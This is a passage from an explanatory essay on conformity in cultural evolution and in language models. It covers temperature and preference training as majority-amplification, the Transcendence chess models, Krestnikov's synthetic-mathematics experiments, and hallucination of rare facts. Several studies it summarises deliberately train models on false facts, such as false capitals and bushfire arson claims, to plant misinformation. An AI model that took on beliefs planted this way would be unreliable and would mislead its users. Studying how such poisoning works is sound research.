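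Variants with no current use also had some value, since some could become useful after the next environmental change. In one unstable environment, raising the share of individual learners from 5% to 30% improved the population's fit, although the average number of useless variants rose from 0.37 to 1.25. Conformity tends to eliminate such variants, so the damage may not show until conditions change.

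### Do people follow these rules?

Experiments suggest that people adjust how much they copy. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2012) reports that participants' use of social information depended on factors including how many others they could observe, how much those others agreed, how hard the task was and how confident they felt.

*Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* (Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath, 2020) compared changes of place with changes over time. Of the 237 participants, 200 played a farming game in groups of four and 37 played alone. In each of 100 rounds, players planted one of four crops, one of which paid more on average than the others. Every five rounds, one member of each group moved to another region, where a different crop was best. The best crop in both regions could also change after every 25 rounds. Players could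 see what their group had planted, but not how much the others had earned.

In the first five rounds after a move, 53% of group members' choices were the best crop, compared with 31% after a change that affected everyone. Those who played alone showed no clear difference between the two situations. Much as the theory predicts, group members relied more on others after a move than after a general change, and they were clearly conformist only after a move.

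Over the whole game, the estimated strength of conformity was 3.3, on the same scale as *s* in the conformist copying function. If two neighbours planted corn and one planted rice, a player with this *s* who considered only frequency would choose corn 91% of the time, compared with 67% for an unbiased copier. Players who gave more weight to social information earned more, but the study did not detect higher earnings among players who were more strongly conformist.

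A direct test of whether conformity improves results produced weaker evidence. In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) had 240 students choose repeatedly between two buttons, either alone or in groups of three that decided by majority. One button was better for the first 60 rounds and the other for the last 40. In half of the groups, members gained a point for siding with the majority and lost two for dissenting.

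During the stable rounds, the groups with this incentive chose the better button 79% of the time and the other groups 69%. The difference was in the predicted direction, but with only 30 groups of each kind it was not statistically significant (p = 0.146), so the benefit remains uncertain. The harm after the change was clearer. The more conformist groups then chose correctly 37% of the time and the others 54%. Just after the change, someone who disagreed with the majority was right more than 60% of the time.

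The payments rewarded agreement itself, which is closer to social pressure than to treating the majority as evidence. The experiment is therefore of limited use for understanding people who follow a majority because they think it is probably right, but it is relevant to opinions people voice to fit in.

People may also learn to follow majorities without having evolved a specific tendency to do so. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, ran six experiments with 1,941 participants. In the first, the majority's choice was usually the rewarding one for some participants and usually the unrewarding one for others. Everyone then chose between two new, equally good options. On their first choice, 92% of participants whose majority had usually been right followed the majority, compared with 30% of the others.

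Participants' learning carried over to a different task, in which they estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Those who had met reliable majorities moved further towards the other person's estimate. Schultner and colleagues explain this with a model that treats the number of people choosing an option as another feature, like its colour, that may predict reward. In their simulations, learners with no inherited strategy came to copy majorities where doing so was rewarded. This is compatible with the evolutionary models, which describe when majority copying is useful and can leave open how people acquire it. But a learner of this kind needs feedback on whether following the majority was a good idea.

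### Fitness and truth

The models differ on how widespread conformity should be, but they give broadly similar conditions for when it is useful. Enough people must keep learning from the world, with better than chance accuracy, for the majority to catch up before conditions change again. Conformity does best when wrong variants are scattered or come from elsewhere, and when it is hard to see directly what succeeds. A corpus can fail the first condition even if its authors were careful, because text written before a change remains in it.

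All these models measure fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, or some other payoff. In Rogers' model, fitness stayed the same while the population became wrong more often. A false belief can even be better for survival than a true one. People who think every wild mushroom is poisonous miss some good meals, but they are safer than people who trust their own ability to tell mushrooms apart.

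Some customs, such as paying a dowry, are like spelling: they are worth following simply because other people follow them. Conformity can keep both customs and beliefs different in neighbouring groups for generations, even when people move between the groups. Henrich and Boyd give the example of the Machiguenga and the Yora, who live in overlapping parts of the Peruvian Amazon and use the same technology but have different ideas about what causes illness. Where those ideas contradict each other, at least one of the two local majorities must be wrong.

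## Do language models match corpus frequencies or exaggerate them?

Right after pretraining, a model comes close to unbiased copying, which means matching the frequencies in its corpus. Most of its conformity, or tendency to exaggerate the majority, comes later, when software picks words using the model's probabilities and when developers train the model further to give answers that people like.

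### Why pretraining matches frequencies

Take again the 100 matching passages that split 60–40 between answers A and B. If a model gives A a probability of *q*, its average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.673 at *q* = 0.6, 0.691 at *q* = 0.69 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.99. A model that was certain of A would do worst, because each B would carry an infinite penalty. The penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. With more than two answers, the penalty is also lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency.

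Real models only approximate this ideal, but large, systematic exaggeration should be rare. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model gave a 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its penalty, and training tends to make such easy improvements. A model without this fault is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct.

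Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Models that had only been pretrained were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

Calibration on a quiz is measured by comparing a model's answers with the truth, not with its training text, so good calibration doesn't prove that the model has matched its corpus. The two agree when the text is mostly accurate. Calibration is an average over many questions, so a calibrated model can still assign a probability of 61% to the false claim about fluoride, as long as about 61% of the claims to which it assigns that probability are true.

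### Temperature sets the strength of conformity

Chatbots write by drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities. At temperature *T*, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them all to add up to 1. If A has a probability of *p* and B has the rest, the chance of drawing A is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

This is the conformist copying function with *s* = 1/*T*. For a model that has learned a 60–40 split, it gives the following results:

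| Temperature | Equivalent *s* | Chance of the 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% |
| Near 0 | Very large | 100% |

The last row is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. The best setting depends on how the split arose. If 100 passages came from independent sources that were each 60% reliable, a 60–40 split would justify an *s* of 20, or a temperature of 0.05. If the passages were copies of five such sources, the right *s* would be 1, and any temperature below 1 would overstate the evidence.

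The match with the conformist function is exact when each answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. With longer answers it is only approximate, partly because people word the same claim in different ways. Someone asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose 60% of passages state A in three equally common wordings, each starting with a different token, while 40% state B in just one. Each wording of A then appears in only 20% of passages. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of A from 60% to 43%, and greedy decoding always produces B because B's wording is the most common, even though A is the more common claim.

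Lowering the temperature also sharpens the probabilities for each token without accounting for what might follow it. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give an example in which 40% of a model's answers begin with a token that could continue in several ways. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that share to 31%. Squaring the probability of each complete answer and then rescaling reduces it to 21%, because the original 40% is split among several answers.

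Sharpening complete answers takes a lot of computation because there are too many to list, but approximate methods exist. On 250 mathematics problems, one such method raised a model's accuracy from 66.8%, when it generated a single answer, to 79.2%, without any information about which answers were correct. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that these methods help when the correct answer is the most probable one but has less than half of the total probability, as in List and Goodin's plurality votes.

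### Models that outplay their teachers

If a low temperature works like a vote, a model could do better than everyone who wrote its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models on written records of the moves in games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated at most 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. They did not give the models the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings.

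At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500 against Stockfish, a chess program. The model that had learned from the weakest players was several hundred points better than the best of them, but it exceeded their ratings only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where every teacher is equally likely to supply any example. In that setting, the model's results at a temperature of 1 are the average of its teachers' results, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

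Lowering the temperature helps because weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among four bad moves. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move from 40% to 64%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. But if the other 60% all choose the same bad move, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of the best move to 31%, and greedy decoding lowers it to zero.

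In the real games, the near-zero temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%.

The third model never got past a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its teachers' errors were not varied enough, and they found less variety in the moves in datasets from higher-rated players. However, the three groups of players differed in skill as well as variety, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

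Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as frequency matching predicts. The high accuracy under greedy decoding depends on the wrong beliefs being scattered, which the researchers ensured by drawing them at random.

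They call this route skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, people write mostly about what they know, which makes correct answers more common in the corpus. For example, a lawyer might be right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 50% of the time, while a doctor has the opposite strengths. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of their text in their own field, a model that matches corpus frequencies will be right 82% of the time, making it more accurate than either person without any conformity. Abreu and colleagues propose that skill selection can help models do well even when non-experts share a misconception, provided the experts write much more about the subject. In their experiment, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the whole.

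The last route, skill generalization, produces answers that no source gave, so a model could not have reached them by counting answers in the corpus. If one expert writes that Ann works at a certain museum and another writes that the museum is in Oslo, a model might combine the two to say that Ann works in Oslo. A simple guessing strategy answered 20% of such questions correctly. A larger model answered 34% correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

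### What post-training does to frequencies

The models behind chatbots also go through post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Many models then train on tasks whose results can be checked.

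Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the ideal result of preference training. If a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, and the model originally found both equally likely, the odds of A against B become

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here *β* controls how strongly the procedure keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. This is again the conformist copying function, with *s* between 10 and 100, but the majority is now among raters rather than passages in the corpus. With *β* = 0.1, an 80–20 preference would ideally become 99.9999% to 0.0001%, and a 60–40 preference would become 98% to 2%, though actual training may not reach this ideal.

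Such strong conformity is useful if raters disagree mainly because some of them are careless. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset used for their study, and that much of this was probably random error. Raters can also correct the corpus when they know more than the people who wrote it, and post-training reduces some popular misconceptions. But where people actually hold different opinions, the same procedure nearly erases the minority opinion.

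Raters also tend to favor text that is typical of the corpus. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, using a pretrained model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

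According to *Verbalized Sampling*, if raters' preference for familiar text has weight *α* and two answers are equally good, ideal preference training raises the answers' original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Even a weight as small as *β* squares the probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Raters who can judge a factual claim may override this preference. When they can't, as may often happen with a claim about fluoride and cancer, it would favour whichever answer is more common in the corpus.

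In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version that reasons before answering kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and one that answers directly kept 34%. Versions that skipped imitation and preference training and only practised on rewarded tasks kept 93% on average.

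The reasoning version lost 62% of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained on text from just two other models. The direct version was trained on more varied sources and lost only 38% at that stage, but it lost another 23% in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of training data matters as well as the method. Losing variety also doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to the majority of its corpus, since a model trained on the output of two others may instead converge on the answers those two give most often.

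Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. On one set of programming tasks, 38% of the decline remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so most of that decline was a loss of variety among good answers.

Other measurements show strong but uneven narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's study of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract mistaken answers. After post-training, all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models vary more than the human text they are supposed to resemble, and that further training on examples can correct the mismatch in either direction.

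Post-training often damages calibration too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this can happen even when accuracy improves, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions were no longer reliably calibrated. So a user who gets the same answer from a model 20 times in a row can't tell whether the model's sources were nearly unanimous or split 60–40.

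The damage is avoidable and only partial. Rewarding only correct answers encourages confident guessing, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that models became better calibrated when training also rewarded calibration. *Verbalized Sampling* found that when users ask for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, models regain about two-thirds of the diversity they had before post-training. Post-trained models must therefore retain much of what they learned about less common answers.

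### Facts too rare to have a majority

Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that pretraining leads to factual errors even if the corpus contains no mistakes. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

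The argument begins with a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday is not in the corpus. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing, so the model may have memorized every one of them and still make the predicted number of errors.

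The model can't infer the missing people's birthdays from other people's, so any date it produces has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It could avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know. But if most text that brings up someone's birthday goes on to state a date, a calibrated model will usually state one too, because it matches the frequencies in its training data.

To prove this, the researchers considered using the model as a classifier of true and false statements. Half of the statements would be true and half would be random false ones, and the classifier would label a statement true if the model's probability for it was above a threshold. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the error rate of this classifier. No classifier can reliably pick out the true birthday of someone who is missing from the corpus, so no calibrated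 model can reliably produce it.

For birthdays, the exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the singleton share is the proportion of training statements whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of training statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton share of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million statements, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With one million statements, it is only 8%. The limit is also close to what is achievable, since the same paper describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is hardly any higher than the singleton share.

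The proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in training. A quiz about celebrities would therefore produce fewer errors. Many real facts follow patterns, which make them easier to guess than birthdays. For example, a person's first name can suggest roughly when they were born. However, mistakes in the corpus and variations in wording would tend to raise the error rate.

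Conformity does not help with these facts. If a corpus states a birthday once and never contradicts it, that date has a corpus frequency of 100% but rests on a single source, and a birthday the corpus never states has no frequency. At a low temperature, DeepSeek-V3 would have repeated one wrong date, which would have hidden the variation in its answers, the best sign that it was guessing.

A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, but only if it departs from the frequencies in its corpus. Post-training could encourage this. However, most of the tests developers use give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and his co-authors propose telling models how confident they need to be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a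 wrong one loses nine, so a guess that is less than 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score.

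## Which answer does a model learn when its training data disagree?

If a corpus contains a correct answer and a wrong one equally often, a model that matches frequencies should split its probability evenly between them. Some models slightly favor the correct answer instead. In experiments where researchers control every error, models tend to do this when the errors are scattered, but usually not when the errors all follow one rule.

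The most detailed of these experiments are in Konstantin Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He wrote a program that generates mathematics problems with worked solutions and trained small models from scratch on its output. His main corpora had 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15.

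The corpora contained different kinds of errors. In one, the program made random slips, such as arriving at 2x + 11. In another, it made the same mistake in every problem of a given type, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. A model can learn the false rule behind these coherent errors as easily as the true one.

### Why pairwise tests overstate a preference for truth

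Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong answer. Suppose that mistakes can take ten equally likely forms, and that a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which form a mistake will take. It therefore gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one.

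To avoid this problem, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his program could have produced, which averaged 12 per problem. The summed share is the correct answer's part of the total:

summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. If the corpus contains equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a model that only matches frequencies scores 50% no matter how many different mistakes there are. A higher score means the model gives the correct answer more weight than its frequency in the corpus.

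A model with a summed share of 50% can still be very accurate at a low temperature if its errors are scattered, because each wrong answer is then less likely than the correct one. This happened with the model that Abreu and colleagues trained on simulated experts. Pairwise tests also detect this advantage, but they can't distinguish it from a preference for truth.

### Random errors against a consistent false rule

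The two measures gave very different pictures of Krestnikov's models:

| Parameters | Pairwise test, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer had 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points above neutral. In the pairwise test, the correct answer beat the wrong one on 87.4% of problems, 37 points above neutral.

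Small models spread some probability over answers that never appeared in their corpus, and all of it counts against the correct answer, so their low summed shares don't show that they favoured mistakes. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any mistakes, the summed share was 99.7% with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% with 3.5 million. A small model could therefore have a weak preference for truth that isn't visible in its summed share.

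The result was similar in a second set of corpora, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution but not both. The largest model's summed share was 59.4% against random errors, and the preference was already visible with 12 million parameters.

Krestnikov found no preference for the correct answer over coherent errors at any model size in his main experiments. The shares in the table are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. The shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3% when he compared only solutions of equal length.

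The type of error also affected the answers the models wrote. Under greedy decoding, the largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Some of this gap probably arises because random errors are spread across many different wrong answers, so the gap does not measure preference alone.

### Errors that a model can predict

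A model might be less likely to learn random errors because they are varied or because it can't predict them. Krestnikov tried to separate these explanations by testing larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems that were not in their training data.

Each wrong answer in these corpora was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which entry was added. For instance, the wrong answer might always be 7 too high when that number ended in 3. The errors still varied, but a model could learn to predict them.

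The summed share then fell to between 43% and 45% at all five sizes, compared with 54% to 57% when the program chose errors at random. The share was between 47% and 50% when the choice depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn. Variety therefore offers little protection if something in the text predicts which error comes next. Errors on the web could work this way if each country had its own version of a myth, since the language of a page would predict the version.

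Even with a share of 43%, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the false rule predicted. In the 474-million-parameter model, it had about 65% of the probability assigned to those two answers. The rest of the probability on wrong answers went to ones that the rule would not have produced. The low share could also mean that the model was less sure how to multiply. Krestnikov couldn't rule this out because the corpora contained different problems.

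### When one answer is more common

With coherent errors, even a modest majority was enough to favour the false answer. Krestnikov varied the proportions in training data for his smallest model:

| Correct solutions | False solutions | Problems on which the model favoured the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 60% | 72% |
| 30% | 70% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |

The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible false answer. The percentages are shares of problems, not the probabilities that the model gave to false answers. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favour the more common answer on every problem, even if that answer led by only 60–40. The 72% is therefore not a sign of conformist copying, and probably reflects how imperfectly such a small model had learned the frequencies.

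Correct answers kept a much larger share of the probability when the errors were random. When an 86-million-parameter model was trained on one, two or four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's total share was 56%, 45% and 36%, respectively. Frequency matching would have given 50%, 33% and 20%. In the last case, wrong answers had 64% of the probability in total, but it was split among about eight wrong answers per problem, so the correct answer could still be the most probable one.

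*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a similar tolerance in models trained to add long numbers. The researchers took a model trained on sums of up to 18 digits and trained it further on 19-digit sums, some with random numbers as answers. It still performed well when 80% of the new answers were wrong. However, most of its earlier training data was correct, so the errors were a much smaller share of all its training data.

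In another experiment, systematic mistakes such as missing digits did more damage than random numbers. The model's own mistakes also did more damage than random ones in an equally accurate dataset.

Models that already know a fact can learn a false replacement for it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a fixed false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The new training text presented these facts in many styles, and the researchers varied how often the false version appeared.

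When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when 90% or more was false. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. Among the remaining answers, the false one made up roughly 10%, 40% and 80 to 90% respectively, not far from its frequency in the new text. When all the new text was false, any correct answers must have come from earlier training.

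Churina and colleagues found that a model's preferences hardly moved for long periods, then suddenly switched to the false answer. When all the new text was false, a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens. Those tokens were a tiny amount compared with the original pretraining data, but they consisted entirely of repeated statements about a few facts.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to his original explanation for the preference. A correct rule compactly describes many answers, whereas random errors have to be memorized one at a time. A learner that stores its data as compactly as possible might therefore favour the truth, and more strongly as the false system becomes harder to describe.

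Two experiments seemed to support this. In the first, the program chose at random among several false rules. The correct answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But its summed share was 48% with one or two rules and 39% with ten. Adding rules had only divided the same probability among more wrong answers.

In the second experiment, the false rule added a number from a table, and Krestnikov varied the table's length from 1 to 64 entries. As the table grew, the largest model's preference for the correct answer over the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 56% to 72%, but the summed share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and he now treats compression as a possible interpretation, not a mechanism he has measured. He also withdrew earlier claims that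 coherent errors do better than chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

Coherent errors kept their share, with one exception. When the table had only one entry, the false rule always added the same number to the first product in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Although this rule is consistent, the correct answer had 55.6% of the probability in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. The solutions were equally long, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

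Another experiment suggests that links to other knowledge could matter. Adding checks that connected the false results to other kinds of calculation raised the correct answer's win rate in the smallest model from 47% to 71% of comparisons. This result comes only from the pairwise test.

### How far does synthetic mathematics generalize?

Krestnikov could list every possible error because his own program made them, which is rarely possible for ordinary text. He also tried replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, and the result for coherent errors was the same. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

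Random replacements were too varied to measure. Each name had about 2,800 possible substitutes on average. Even a model that had never seen a false paragraph gave most of the probability to these substitutes combined and only 5.6% to the true name.

The preference for truth over random errors is also small, and it may depend on the model's design. An older design with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2%, while a newer one of almost the same size reached 56.8%. All of these models are much smaller than commercial chatbots. Unlike an isolated algebra rule, a real misconception also has to compete with a large body of related text.

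### How text can teach a model to represent truth

In real text, false claims tend to appear near other false claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes how a model could learn from this pattern. Shauli Ravfogel and his co-authors trained very small models on pairs of claims, such as France's capital followed by Churchill's nationality. In each pair, either both answers were correct or both were random.

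Suppose that 80% of the pairs are correct. A model that ignores the first fact can give the right nationality a probability of only about 80%. If the first fact says that the capital of France is Rome, a better model can infer that the nationality will be random too. If it says Paris, the model can be certain of the nationality. When there are very many possible answers, tracking whether the first fact is true reduces the average penalty for the second by

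−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

where *ρ* is the share of correct pairs. The saving is 1 bit when half of the pairs are correct, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The incentive is therefore greatest when true and false text are equally common.

Even at 99%, the models learned to track truth, but only after they had memorized the facts, which took fewer than 1,000 batches of examples. At that stage, a model confidently predicted the correct second answer even if the first was false. After about 7,500 batches, it began to represent whether the first answer was true and became less confident about the second when the first was false.

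The simplest version of the model combines the answer it has memorized with the one in the text. If they match, they partly cancel and leave a smaller internal signal. A later step scales all signals to the same overall size, which in this case strengthens the prediction of the next fact. If the answers differ, they don't cancel this way, and the next prediction is weaker.

Ravfogel and his co-authors then tested Llama 3 8B, an open model trained on ordinary text, with statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer in the next statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, could tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. Shifting those numbers in the direction associated with truth tended to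 make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements.

These results fit the idea that models learn about truth from claims that appear together, but they don't establish how Llama acquired the ability. The researchers think their mechanism is probably one of several.

"Truth" in the small models also means the most common answer in training. If most of a corpus said that Churchill was French, the same process would mark "Churchill was British" as false. A model with such an encoding could use well-known facts to judge the rest of a page, but it would misjudge pages that correct a popular mistake.

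### Does the losing answer disappear?

A model can learn an error without applying it elsewhere. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that memorized false sums such as 42 + 58 = 137 but still added other numbers correctly. This helps explain why scattered errors do so little harm, since each affects only the example it came from.

Models can also keep both sides of a contradiction. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as where the person had studied. The researchers traced how each prediction developed from layer to layer.

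In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate through the middle layers whether or not the training data contained contradictions. From about layer 40, the model trained on contradictory biographies became uncertain again as probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues found no component that settled conflicts in general, and they suggest that separate parts of a model may store the competing facts.

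A model's answer to a direct question may therefore be a poor guide to how it will use a fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. In direct tests, the models then favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95.8% of the time.

The researchers also tested the models with a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital was in a particular group of four out of eight cities, and a fixed procedure used the answers to pick one city. It picked the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the model, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same amount of training on true statements. Unlike the direct tests, the game did not resemble the training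 sentences, so the training may have changed how the models completed a familiar sentence more than how they used the fact.

A model can also repeat a false story without all of its original details. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on these posts and asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Some of the 15 answers described the arrests without giving the false number.

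## Why do language models repeat popular misconceptions?

A popular misconception is usually a coherent error, because people who get the answer wrong tend to give the same wrong answer. In the experiments with artificial corpora, models generally showed no preference for the truth over such errors. So we should expect a model trained on the web to learn many misconceptions, and early models did repeat them. Current assistants correct many of the best-known ones, largely because of post-training.

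### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked one of them, about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but only because it had not learned multiplication properly. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

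To find such questions, Lin and her co-authors tested their drafts on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, without testing them first.

At best, GPT-3 avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, but only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The models answered at a temperature of zero, so a misconception only had to be slightly more probable than the truth to appear every time.

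Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Some of the small models' advantage came from giving answers with little information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Since the researchers chose many of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, its errors could have come from odd phrasing. But when they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size, although nobody had chosen questions to make it fail. Imitation of the training text is the best explanation for many of the errors, but the researchers inferred that the false answers were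 common in that text rather than counting how often they appeared.

### How newer models score

In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. They reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Larger models no longer did worse, even if they had only been pretrained, but the creators were unsure whether this also held when pretrained-only models wrote their own answers.

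Among models of similar general ability, those that had only been pretrained still scored well below chatbots, which suggests that post-training makes a large difference. The creators think it mainly improves a model's tendency to give the true answer, rather than the background knowledge needed to answer correctly.

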